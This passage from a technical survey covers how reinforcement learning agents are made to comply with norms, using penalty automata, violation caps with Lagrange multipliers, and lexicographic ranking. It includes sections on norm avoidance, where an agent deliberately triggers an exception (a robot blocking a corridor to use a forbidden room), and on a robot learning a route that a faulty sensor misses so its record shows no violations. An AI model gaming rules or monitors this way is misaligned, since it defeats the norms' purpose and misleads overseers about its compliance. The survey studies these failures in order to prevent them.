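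Separate penalties also make contrary-to-duty obligations possible, which are obligations that apply once another norm has been broken. In another test, the merchant incurred a penalty of 5 for entering a dangerous area and a further 120 if bandits attacked it there and it did not give up its goods. It gave up its goods in the one dangerous area it had to cross and avoided the next. A single formula requiring compliance with both norms would be false once the merchant entered the first area, so it would give the merchant no reason to give up its goods.

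A normative restraining bolt gives no extra reward for a step without a violation, so the agent no longer gains by prolonging the episode. For the delivery robot that never slips, the return from waiting is 0 again, and the compliant route is best for every penalty above 2.44. If every route carries some risk of a violation, the robot may still wait to avoid a penalty, but it gains nothing from the delay itself.

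The designer still has to choose the penalties. Neufeld and colleagues chose them by trial and error. Their later method, ordered restraining bolts, calculates them from a ranking of the norms.

### Permissions

An agent cannot violate a permission, so a permission has no violation specification. When a permission makes an exception to a prohibition, the bolt represents the permission as another formula, with a positive reward that cancels the penalty. In the merchant's world, taking wood carried a penalty of 100. A permission allowed the merchant to take wood if it was carrying none, and doing so gave a reward of 100. Both formulas became true when the merchant took its first piece of wood, so the net penalty was zero. Only the prohibition applied to the second piece, and the trained merchant took wood exactly once.

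The exception formula has to describe the permitted act as well as the circumstances. If the merchant earned 100 merely for carrying no wood, it would be rewarded for inactivity and would again have an incentive to linger. The reward also has to match the penalty. If the designer later raises the penalty for taking wood to 200 but leaves the reward at 100, the merchant has a net loss of 100 for the permitted act.

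### Norm avoidance

Permissions can also give the agent a way round a norm. Suppose the delivery robot is permitted to go through the room if the corridor on the compliant route is blocked. The robot can push a trolley from the depot into the corridor with one action. It can then go through the room and deliver the parcel on its fourth action, for a return of 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. The exception cancels the penalty for entering the room, however large it is. The compliant route has a return of only 5.90, so the robot blocks the corridor.

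An agent can follow the formal rules but circumvent their purpose, which Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues call norm avoidance in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Alcaraz, who studies the problem at greater length in his thesis, compares it to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they could go outside. He also describes a version of Pac-Man in which the agent must not eat ghosts, but may eat an orange ghost beside it in self-defence. Because eating ghosts earns points, the agent has a reason to seek out orange ghosts.

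Normative restraining bolts are vulnerable to this because they penalise only violations, so an agent can avoid the penalty either by complying with a norm or by making it inapplicable. The problem also arises without penalties. Alcaraz noticed it in an agent with a normative supervisor, and a filter that allows an action under some exception gives the agent the same reason to bring about that exception.

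His definition separates non-compliance from violation. An agent fails to comply whenever it does what a norm forbids, even if an exception applies. It violates the norm only if no exception applies. Alcaraz says that an exception "defeats" a norm, and he treats non-compliance with a defeated norm as avoidance unless the agent has one of two excuses:

- Something other than the agent defeated the norm, and the agent has no compliant way to reach its goal.
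- The agent defeated the norm on a compliant path to one of its goals, and could not have reached that goal compliantly without defeating it.

As worded, the formal definition seems to require both excuses, but either is enough in the test cases. The delivery robot has neither excuse if it blocks the corridor so that it can use the room. It has the first excuse if a caretaker blocked the corridor and there is no other way round. It might have the second excuse if it had to leave the trolley in the corridor to complete another delivery.

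To tell these cases apart, Alcaraz gives the agent an additional Q-value that estimates whether each action will lead to the norm's defeat. The agent is responsible if it chooses an action that makes defeat more likely than another available action would. The robot is responsible if it pushes the trolley, because that makes defeat certain and setting off along the corridor does not. If a caretaker has already blocked the corridor, every action has the same value, so the robot is not responsible.

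These Q-values record whether a norm is defeated along a path, without summing defeats over time. A defeated norm stays defeated at every later step, so a sum would make the agent look responsible merely for taking a longer path.

### Three remedies and their results

Alcaraz proposes three remedies, all of which rank several criteria and use each one only to break ties in those above it:

- Lex first minimises violations, then non-compliance with norms that the agent itself defeated. It considers the task reward last.
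- Lex-C adds two criteria before the task reward. It prefers actions that reach more goals, then those with less non-compliance, regardless of who defeated the norm.
- Lex-O uses the same order as Lex-C, but its second criterion excuses an agent that defeated a norm on a compliant path to a goal.

The test cases vary in whether the agent defeated the norm itself, whether it has a compliant alternative, and whether defeating the norm also serves a second goal. Two of the eight combinations make no sense, because an agent cannot defeat a norm to serve another goal if something else has already defeated it. Alcaraz built a small deterministic environment for each of the other six and compared the remedies with a policy that maximises reward alone.

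| Situation | Desired behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks the road, and a car may then use the pavement | Use the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but with a longer detour | Take the detour | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An energy user may buy from the national grid only if it runs short, and can cause the shortage itself | Don't cause the shortage | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
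| The same, but the user runs short by sharing energy with neighbours | Share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
| A tram may speed only if it is late, and can make itself late by waiting for passengers | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but waiting at a busy stop serves a second goal | Wait, then shorten the next stop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Correct** | | **1 of 6** | **4 of 6** | **5 of 6** | **6 of 6** |

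Lex fails in the detour case because the agent didn't block the road itself, so the second criterion counts no violations and the task reward determines its choice. Lex-C corrects this by counting non-compliance regardless of who defeated the norm. The case of the generous energy user is debatable. Alcaraz thinks the user should be free to buy energy after sharing, but says anyone who disagrees can use Lex-C, which would then be right in all six cases.

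These results show that the remedies implement the definition they were designed for, but not how often norm avoidance occurs in practice. They also leave open whether the remedies would work in a large environment where actions have uncertain effects and the agent has only rough estimates of its Q-values.

All three remedies depend on identifying who defeated the norm, because their second criterion counts only what the agent itself does. Lex depends on this most, since the robot goes through the room if Lex wrongly attributes the blocked corridor to a caretaker. Lex-C and Lex-O would still choose the compliant route, because it reaches the same goal with less non-compliance, but this safeguard fails when the agent can reach more goals by not complying. Lex-C and Lex-O also need the designer to specify which states count as goals.

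Responsibility is hard to establish from learned estimates because, under Alcaraz's definition, any difference in the Q-values for defeat makes the agent responsible. A small estimation error could therefore change whether the agent counts as responsible. Alcaraz also leaves open the problem of agents that help one another. If one robot blocks the corridor for another, the second robot has not defeated the norm and may use the room.

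A designer who foresees a trick can penalise it. For example, a penalty above 1.39 for pushing the trolley into the corridor would make the compliant route better again. Alcaraz's remedies are meant for tricks that nobody has foreseen.

### When the labels are wrong

So far, the labels "room", "delivered" and "bell" have always been correct. In practice, sensors or programs that interpret images produce these labels and can get them wrong. The agent learns to avoid whatever triggers the penalty, which may differ from what the norm forbids.

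Suppose the sensor at the room's door registers a real entry with probability h, and registers a false one with probability f when the robot passes on the compliant route. For a robot that never slips, the break-even penalty is

p = 2.20 / (0.9 × (h − f))

With h = 0.5 and no false alarms, this gives the 4.88 calculated earlier. If one compliant trip in ten triggers a false alarm, the penalty has to exceed 6.10. It must now also stay below about 66, because above that the robot waits in the depot, just as it would if it really slipped into the room on one trip in ten. If compliant trips trigger alarms as often as violating ones, no penalty makes the robot take the compliant route.

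Errors that follow a pattern can be worse than random ones. If the sensor misses robots that enter along the left-hand wall, the robot can learn to take that route. Its record will show no violations, and a designer who uses the same sensor to evaluate the robot will conclude that it complies.

A labelling error can also persist in the automaton's state. A false "room" label adds only one penalty, after which the automaton resets, but if the label "delivered" is false, the deadline automaton moves from "pending" to "idle" and the robot can then miss the bell without a penalty. Such errors also matter after training, because the agent still uses the automaton's state to choose its actions.

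*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) illustrates this with a robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot cannot reliably distinguish gold from worthless pyrite. In one cell that contains only pyrite, it estimates a 60% chance of gold. If the automaton uses the more likely label, the robot digs there once and heads for the depot with nothing of value.

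Keeping a probability for each automaton state can still make the agent overconfident, because repeated errors are not independent. If the robot digs five times in the same cell and treats each reading as new evidence, its estimated probability of having found gold rises from 60% to 99%, although it has learned nothing new. Li and colleagues show that a model trained to estimate the automaton's state directly from the whole history can avoid this mistake.

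*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder problem of learning the automaton itself from noisy labels. The agent keeps a probability for each automaton state and learns a new automaton when an episode appears to contradict the current one. It performed about as well as agents with handmade automata and better than agents that used a recurrent neural network to remember the past. However, these experiments concerned tasks, and norms are more difficult because the agent may profit from the errors.

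Research on normative restraining bolts has so far assumed correct labels. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) trained agents on images from Pac-Man but gave them the correct automaton states. They expect false or missing violation labels to cause undeserved or missed penalties, slower learning and worse policies. Even with correct labels, their image-based agents struggled when a penalty for a missed deadline conflicted with a prohibition, because the penalty came long after the actions that caused it.

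## What does a cap on expected violations add to a fixed penalty?

The right penalty size depends on facts the designer may not know. With a violation cap, the designer instead decides how much violation is acceptable, and the learning algorithm searches for a penalty that keeps the agent within that limit.

In a constrained Markov decision process, the formal model for caps, a policy is feasible if its expected cost per episode is at most the limit d. To cap violations, the designer sets the cost to 1 for each violation and 0 for everything else. Each norm can have its own cost and limit, so the designer doesn't have to put the norms on a common scale.

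Suppose the delivery robot never slips and the cap is 0.2 violations per episode. If the robot takes the short route with probability x, its expected number of violations is x and its expected return is 5.90 + 2.20x. The best policy that meets the cap takes the short route 20% of the time, which gives an expected return of about 6.34. A robot that always had to take the same route could meet the cap only by taking the compliant one, with an expected return of 5.90.

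Unlike the break-even penalty, this answer doesn't depend on the reward for a delivery. The cap also allows compromises that a fixed penalty doesn't. If the robot enters the room on 5% of its trips by the compliant route and the cap is 0.02, it can take that route 40% of the time and otherwise wait. The disadvantage is that whenever violations increase its reward, the agent commits as many as the cap permits.

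### A penalty that adjusts itself

Most algorithms for this problem use the Lagrangian, which combines the return and the cap in one expression:

L(π, λ) = E[return] − λ (E[violations] − d)

Here π is the policy and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a number that cannot be negative. For any fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so an agent that maximises L is maximising its return with a penalty of λ per violation. The algorithm adjusts λ in the opposite direction, to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the cap, this means raising λ, and if the policy is below the cap, it means lowering λ towards 0. After each episode or batch of episodes, the algorithm applies the update

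λ ← max(0, λ + η (violations − d))

where η is a step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation.

Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.5, and the robot always takes the better route for the current λ. The robot discounts the penalty like any other reward, so the two routes still tie at λ = 2.44. Each trip through the room raises λ by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and each compliant trip lowers it by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

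The robot goes through the room on its first seven deliveries, raising λ to 2.8. Four compliant deliveries then lower λ to 2.4, just below the break-even penalty, so the robot goes through the room again and λ returns to 2.8. From then on, every fifth delivery is a violation. The robot commits 25 violations in its first 100 deliveries and 205 in its first 1,000, so its average violation rate approaches the cap from above.

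### Why no fixed penalty gives the mixture

The robot meets the cap in the long run, but it never follows the policy of taking the short route with probability 0.2. The short route is better when the multiplier is below 2.44, and the compliant route is better when it is above 2.44. At exactly 2.44, every mixture of the two has the same penalised return, including going through the room every time, so a designer who knew the right multiplier still could not use it as a fixed penalty to make the robot choose the 20% mixture.

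Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, call the contrary belief the "scalarization fallacy". An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one may not. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2015), the optimal policy needs to randomise in no more states than there are constraints. The delivery robot has one cap and randomises in one state, the depot.

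*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) compares the problem to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move with probability 1/3, all of Alice's strategies do equally well on average. She should still play at random, because Bob could change his strategy to exploit anything else. The multiplier λ corresponds to Bob, because the algorithm would raise it if the robot always took the short route at λ = 2.44.

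The same essay concedes that random behaviour is hard to justify in applications such as autonomous driving, where people expect decisions to be explainable and someone to be accountable for them. But deterministic policies can have a much lower return, and deciding whether any of them satisfies all the constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

Moskovitz and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty works when the limit is close to an extreme. For the robot that never slips, any penalty above 2.44 produces the policy that is best under a cap of 0. So if the agent should never break a norm, a cap adds only an automatic search for a large enough penalty. The mixtures matter when the designer will tolerate some violations.

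### Making the multiplier part of the state

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that fixed penalties can fail in very simple problems. In its example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. The best policy is to choose between the two available moves with a fair coin toss at every step, which divides the agent's time equally among the three places.

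Suppose the agent instead earns 1 for each step at the base and a fixed weight for each step in a region. If both weights are below 1, it returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the two regions. If either weight is above 1, it stays permanently in the region with the larger weight. If both are 1, all policies earn the same. As with the delivery robot, no choice of weights makes the best policy earn more than every other policy.

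Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by adding the multipliers to the agent's state, much as a restraining bolt adds the state of an automaton. During training, the agent encounters many values of the multipliers and learns the best behaviour for each. After training, software keeps updating the multipliers and the agent responds to them. A delivery robot trained this way would learn both routes and go through the room on every fifth delivery. Its multiplier tracks how far the robot is over or under its allowance.

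They prove that the long-run average then satisfies every constraint with probability one. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare, that rewards are bounded, and that the averages used in the updates are unbiased. The theorem doesn't cover a cap of exactly 0 violations, because no policy can have fewer than 0. In a larger test, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

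The average reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size η, so smaller steps guarantee a smaller shortfall. But they also slow the correction of violations. With a step size of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the delivery robot would go through the room on its first 31 deliveries instead of its first seven. Starting λ above 2.44 would avoid this, but the designer would need to know roughly what the break-even penalty is.

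### Getting a single policy that meets the cap

Most Lagrangian methods change the policy gradually during training and then deploy the last version. An agent takes time to relearn its behaviour after λ changes, and λ keeps changing in the meantime. Suppose the delivery robot makes five more trips on its old route each time the better route changes. It settles into a cycle of seven deliveries through the room followed by 28 compliant ones. On average, 20% of deliveries still go through the room, but if training stops during those seven, the deployed robot will always go through it.

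Moskovitz and colleagues observed this with a simulated walker that had to keep its height below a limit. Within a single training run, the walker alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. The average over several runs looked stable because it hid this alternation.

*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that guarantees for such methods usually apply to a mixture of all the policies from training, from which the user draws one at random. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, and any one of them may badly violate the constraints. If the owner of the delivery robot draws one policy and keeps it, the cap holds on average over the draw, but the owner has a 20% chance of getting a robot that breaks the norm on every delivery.

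Newer methods give guarantees for the final policy. *ReLOAD* uses "optimistic" updates, which double the current gradient and subtract the previous one. These updates damp the cycle only if the algorithm applies them to both the policy and the multiplier. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) reports an experiment in which the last policy from a standard method violated its constraint, while two damped methods came close to the best feasible policy.

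Lu and colleagues use entropy regularisation, the bonus for unpredictable actions. With this bonus, each value of λ has a single best policy, which changes smoothly as λ changes. Suppose the delivery robot chooses only between its two routes and receives a bonus of 0.1 times the entropy of that choice. It then takes the short route half the time at a penalty of 2.44, 20% of the time at 2.59 and 4% of the time at 2.80. A fixed penalty can now produce the desired mixture, but the designer must know the right value very precisely, so adjusting λ automatically is still useful.

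For the simplest method that Lu and colleagues analyse, the number of policy updates needed grows roughly as 1/ε³·⁵, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates. Their proofs cover policies stored as tables or built from fixed features, but not deep neural networks.

### Ant-Circle and later experiments

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) includes an early comparison between constraints and fixed penalties in deep reinforcement learning. In its Ant-Circle task, a simulated four-legged robot earned rewards for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot collected the rewards but incurred massive constraint costs. With a coefficient of 5, it kept those costs down but never learned to earn any reward. The only other coefficient tested was 50, so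 a value between 1 and 5 might have worked.

Recent results also suggest that a penalty that suits one task may not suit another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in five environments. The largest multiplier that preserved at least 75% of the unpenalised return was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

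Achiam and colleagues' own method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), calculates a new multiplier for every update instead of adjusting the old one. Each update maximises the estimated return while keeping the estimated cost below the limit and the policy close to the previous one. In their experiments, CPO kept costs near the limit for most of training. The ordinary Lagrangian method usually met the limit in the end, but it exceeded the limit in Ant-Circle around iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the multiplier that had been adequate while it could barely move was no longer enough.

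CPO has a guarantee for each update, but a weak one. The new policy's expected cost can exceed the limit by up to

√(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ limits the size of the update and ε measures how much the new policy's actions change the expected cost in the worst state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 1,400ε. Small updates keep ε small, but the bound still allows large violations. Achiam and colleagues therefore added a safety margin by also counting the predicted risk of entering an unsafe state as a cost.

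Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, kept the adjustable multiplier, λ, but made it change much more slowly than the policy. Their method, RCPO, subtracts λ times the cost from the reward at every step, so ordinary algorithms can learn from the penalized reward. It updates λ using the original constraint. They tested RCPO on six simulated robots with a cap of 25% on average motor torque. Each cell in the table below gives torque, then reward.

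| Robot | No penalty | Fixed coefficient of 0.1 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, 0 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

RCPO ended below or close to the cap for every robot without separate tuning, whereas the fixed coefficient left two robots above the cap and one with no reward. But RCPO slightly exceeded the cap for three robots and did badly with the walker, which already met the cap without a penalty and earned more than five times as much reward that way.

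Later methods are designed to make the multiplier respond faster. The ordinary update adds up past violations, so λ is still low when violations begin and still high after they end. PID Lagrangian methods, based on control engineering, also adjust λ according to the current excess over the limit and how fast that excess is changing. *CSPO* adds a second correction to λ that applies only while the policy exceeds its limit. The correction grows with the excess but, to avoid overshooting, is weaker where a small change in the policy has a large effect on costs.

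The experiments in *CSPO* covered nine simulated tasks, each with a limit of 25 units of cost per episode. Averaged over the last 100 rounds of training, CSPO's costs were below the limit in all nine tasks, while those of PPO-Lag, a standard Lagrangian method, exceeded it in four. CSPO also recovered faster after exceeding the limit. On the navigation task PointGoal, it took an average of 3.1 rounds, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lag. With a four-legged robot, CSPO took 5.2 rounds and PPO-Lag took 14.0.

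Faster recovery didn't always mean fewer violations. CSPO had 66 violations on PointGoal, against 112 for PPO-Lag, but it had about as many as PPO-Lag with the four-legged robot (123 and 122) and more on another navigation task (104 and 83). CSPO didn't always get the highest reward either. On the half-cheetah task, a PID method stayed within the limit and got a reward of 2,798, compared with CSPO's 2,008.

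### What a cap guarantees

A cap limits average violations, and the guarantee usually applies only once training has converged. It also depends on assumptions. The proof for RCPO, for example, assumes that the agent already meets the cap whenever small changes to its policy can no longer reduce its expected violations. If that assumption fails, the agent may settle on a policy that violates the cap. If no policy can meet the cap, the multiplier grows without limit.

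The ordinary Lagrangian method involves violations during training, because λ rises only after the agent has exceeded the cap. The delivery robot makes seven trips through the room before it first takes the compliant route. CPO is designed to keep the agent near the limit throughout training, but it also controls only expected costs, and its estimates can be wrong.

A cap on the average also allows large differences between episodes. Suppose an episode is a day with ten deliveries, and the cap is an average of two violations a day. A robot that takes the short route through the room with probability 0.2 on each delivery meets the cap exactly, but enters the room more than twice on 32% of days. Another robot could meet the same cap by going through the room on every delivery on one day in five and avoiding it on the other four.

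*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cap on expected cost from stricter requirements. A designer can limit the probability that an episode exceeds a given cost, limit the expected size of the excess, or require every episode to stay within the limit. The paper's method adds the cost so far to the agent's state and penalises only episodes that go over the limit. The delivery robot could then use the short route twice a day and the compliant route the rest of the time.

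They also derive a penalty that guarantees a chosen probability. For an episode to exceed the limit c with probability at most α, it is enough to set the penalty per unit of cost to

(best return without the limit − best return when every episode obeys it) / (αc)

If each delivery counts equally towards the day's return, the robot earns 81.0 a day without the limit and 63.4 with at most two entries. For α = 0.05, the formula gives a penalty of about 176 per entry on any day with more than two. In this simple case, 1.76 per entry is enough to remove any gain from exceeding the limit. The formula gives a much larger penalty because it has to cover every environment with the same two returns, including those where the agent can exceed the limit by accident. As the penalty tends to infinity, the optimal policy keeps every episode within the limit, provided such a policy exists, but large penalties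 bring back the learning problems of fixed penalties.

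## What happens when compliance is ranked above the task?

When compliance is ranked above the task, the agent first finds the policies with the fewest expected violations, then chooses among them by task return. No reward, however large, can make it accept an extra expected violation. Under a cap, by contrast, an agent that gains reward from violations will commit as many as the cap permits.

A ranking also helps when norms conflict. *LPPG-RL* (2025), which develops a ranked learning method for robots and vehicles, points out that unranked constraints may have no solution if they conflict. If the designer ranks the norms, there is always a best policy. The agent complies with the highest norm as far as it can, then with the next one, and pursues the task last.

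### Two sets of Q-values

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used an algorithm called thresholded lexicographic Q-learning. The agent keeps one table of Q-values for the task and another for violations, in which each violation counts as −1 and everything else as 0. It then chooses an action in three steps:

1. Look up the violation Q-value of each available action, and lower any value above a chosen threshold to that threshold.
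2. Keep the actions with the highest resulting value.
3. Of these, take the action with the highest task Q-value.

Violation Q-values are never above 0, so a threshold of 0 has no effect on the first step, where the agent keeps only the actions with the least expected violation. With a lower threshold, all actions that reach it count as equally compliant.

The delivery robot that never slips has these Q-values in the depot:

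| Action | Violations | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | −0.90 | 8.10 |
| Compliant route | 0 | 5.90 |
| Wait one step | 0 | 5.31 |

The robot discards the short route and takes the compliant one, because it is worth more than waiting.

The figure for waiting depends on a change to the learning rule. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the robot will take the most rewarding action next, which is the short route, so it values waiting at 0.9 × 8.10 = 7.29. The robot would then keep waiting, at every step, for a trip that the ranking never lets it take. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoids this with an update that considers only the next actions that the higher-ranked objectives allow, as Schiehl explains in *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023). Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 5.90 = 5.31.

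Neufeld's method, norm-guided reinforcement learning, combines two tables of this kind with a normative supervisor. The supervisor usually blocks actions, but here it only gives feedback. A theorem prover checks whether the norms forbid the agent's action in its current state, and if they do, the agent receives a penalty in the violation table. The designer doesn't need to list the forbidden combinations of state and action by hand.

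### Why the size of the penalty stops mattering

The designer doesn't need to choose the size of the penalty either. Neufeld proves that a policy that is best for compliance under one penalty is best under every other. Let V_p be the expected discounted sum of penalties that a policy incurs when each violation costs p. Changing the cost to q doesn't change when the violations happen, so for every policy

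V_q = (q/p) × V_p

Changing the size of the penalty multiplies every policy's violation total by the same positive factor, so the policies' order stays the same. If the penalty for entering the room rises from 1 to 1,000, the short route's violation value falls from −0.90 to −900, but the compliant route's remains 0. The robot chooses the compliant route in both cases, and would also do so with a penalty of 0.001. When it weighed the penalty against the task, it chose that route only if the penalty was above 2.44.

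This independence holds only while the threshold is 0. With a threshold of −0.5, the robot rejects the short route if the penalty is 1, but if the penalty is 0.5, the route's value is −0.45, which meets the threshold. The theorem also assumes the same penalty for every violation. If the penalty for missing a deadline is five times the penalty for entering the room, that ratio still affects which norm the agent breaks when it cannot obey both.

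With a single penalty, the agent learns only whether an action is forbidden. Suppose a norm requires action a, and a contrary-to-duty obligation requires b if the agent doesn't do a. Doing b then incurs the same penalty as doing an unrelated action c, so the agent has no reason to prefer b. Neufeld later added a count of violated norms as a further criterion.

The theorem describes ideal policies, and trained agents fall short of them. Neufeld tested the method in a version of Pac-Man with one ghost and a grid of 5 × 3 cells. In this video game, the player eats food pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Eating a "power pellet" lets Pac-Man eat ghosts for 200 points each, but a norm in the test forbade eating them. After 9,000 training games, an agent without the norm ate 0.851 ghosts per game and won 68.5% of its games. The agent that ranked compliance above the task ate 0.142 ghosts per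 game and won 82.0%.

Imperfect learning probably caused most of the remaining violations. Schiehl trained similar agents on the same maze. After 9,000 training games, one agent ate 118 ghosts in 1,000 test games, but five agents with 19,000 training games averaged 37. Five agents that used neural networks instead of tables ate six ghosts in total over 5,000 games and won 95% of those games.

### Reproducing the ranking with ordinary penalties

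Most reinforcement learning software expects a single reward, which is one reason to build the ranking of compliance above the task into the reward itself. *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, 2025) gives another reason, which is that a designer may want to publish a training environment in which any agent learns to comply, whatever algorithm its owner uses.

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar proved in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021) that a large enough penalty can rule out every policy that falls short ethically, provided the environment is finite and some policy is best by every ethical measure at once. Such an environment has finitely many deterministic policies, and for each one that falls short, some penalty is large enough to make it worse than a policy that doesn't. The largest of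 these penalties rules out all of them.

To find the smallest sufficient penalty, the algorithm first computes the convex hull, here the set of policies that are best for at least one penalty size. It does this with convex hull value iteration. Ordinary value iteration stores a single number for each state and action, while this method stores all the combinations of task return and violations that could turn out best. The algorithm then selects the highest-ranked policy and solves a set of inequalities for the smallest penalty that makes this policy better than the others.

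For the delivery robot that never slips, the hull contains the short route, with a return of 8.10 and 0.9 discounted violations, and the compliant route, with 5.90 and none. Waiting is absent because the compliant route beats it at every penalty. The ranking prefers the compliant route, so the penalty w must satisfy

5.90 > 8.10 − 0.9w

This gives w > 2.44, the same break-even penalty as before, but the algorithm finds it without anyone first identifying the tempting violation.

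Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues demonstrated the method on a game in which garbage blocks an agent's way. The agent can throw it at another agent, move it aside harmlessly or take it to a bin. Throwing it incurs a penalty of 10, and putting it in the bin earns an ethical reward of 10. A single weight multiplies both, and the best policy changes as the weight grows:

| Policy | Task return | Discounted ethical reward | Best when the weight is |
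|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | below 0.24 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent | 2.27 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Take the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

They set the weight to 0.71, and a Q-learning agent learned to use the bin.

The method extends to several ranked objectives. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, proved that weights can reproduce any ranking in a finite environment. They combine the lowest-ranked objectives into a single reward, then find a weight for the next one up. That weight must exceed the largest ratio of lower-ranked reward gained to higher-ranked reward lost, over all states and competing policies. When there is more than one weight to choose, the smallest ones can be found with a linear program, which minimises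 a sum subject to linear inequalities and can be solved with standard solvers.

The hull is difficult to compute. Their algorithm handled up to seven objectives and almost a million states in under five hours, but the computation required grew exponentially with the number of objectives. A later version of the work, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), includes a simulated car whose behaviour depends on how safety, comfort and reaching its destination are ranked.

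Methods that use less computation find only an approximate weight. Mayoral-Macau first trains a reference agent with compliance ranked above the task, then searches for roughly the smallest weight at which an ordinary agent behaves as ethically as the reference agent. *Safety embedding* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) reports that this search took about 86% of the computation in earlier experiments, and proposes skipping it. Training the reference agent already involves adjusting Lagrange multipliers to keep safety above the task, so the method reuses the final coefficients as weights in the reward. This is much faster, but Lagrangian training can cycle instead of settling, in which case the weights would depend on when training stopped.

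### Ordered restraining bolts

The designers of the first normative restraining bolts chose the penalties by trial and error. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld and colleagues replaced this step with a ranking. The designer of an ordered normative restraining bolt writes the violation specifications and ranks them by priority. Software adds the automata to the agent's state, computes the convex hull and selects the policy that the ranking prefers. It then calculates the set of penalties with the smallest sum that makes this policy optimal, and the agent trains with those penalties in the usual way.

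Every optimal policy under these penalties provably respects the ranking. It first minimises the discounted count of violations of the highest norm, then does the same for the next norm among the policies that remain, and so on. With a discount factor of 0.9, two violations seven steps from now count as 2 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.96, less than one violation now. An agent may therefore delay a violation even if this leads to more violations in total.

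One test of the method used the merchant that gathers goods and sells them at a market. The merchant's highest norm was to reach the market before sunset, and the next was to stay out of dangerous areas. The norms conflicted because every route to the market went through a dangerous area. With only the norm about danger, the merchant circled near its home until the episode ended. With both norms ranked, it crossed the first dangerous area, reached the market in time and avoided a second one, although the path through it offered more goods.

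The calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing sunset and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The more important norm had the smaller penalty, so ranking the norms by penalty would reverse their priorities. This happens because the penalties also have to offset the task reward. The merchant already has a reason to reach the market, where it is paid for its goods, so the deadline probably needs only a small penalty. Avoiding danger conflicts with the task, because the merchant must give up the goods beyond the second area.

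The second test again used the contrary-to-duty obligation to give up the goods if bandits attack in a dangerous area. The algorithm set the penalties at 2.9 for entering such an area and 67.7 for keeping the goods, so the earlier hand-picked penalties of 5 and 120 were nearly twice as large as necessary. The merchant behaved the same way under both sets of penalties. The experimenters required the merchant to keep moving towards the market because it might otherwise have stayed at home.

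In the third test, the prohibition on taking wood applied from the start, but the permission to take some when carrying none took effect only after 15 steps of the episode. The calculated penalty was 88.1, and the permitted act earned an equal reward. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second once the permission applied, and then took no more.

The agent can suspend a norm without retraining because it has separate Q-values for each norm. The software gives the suspended norm a weight of zero when adding up the Q-values. It may have to solve the linear program again, but it can reuse the convex hull. But the stored Q-values estimate returns under the old policy, so choosing actions by the new weights improves on that policy but may not produce the best one.

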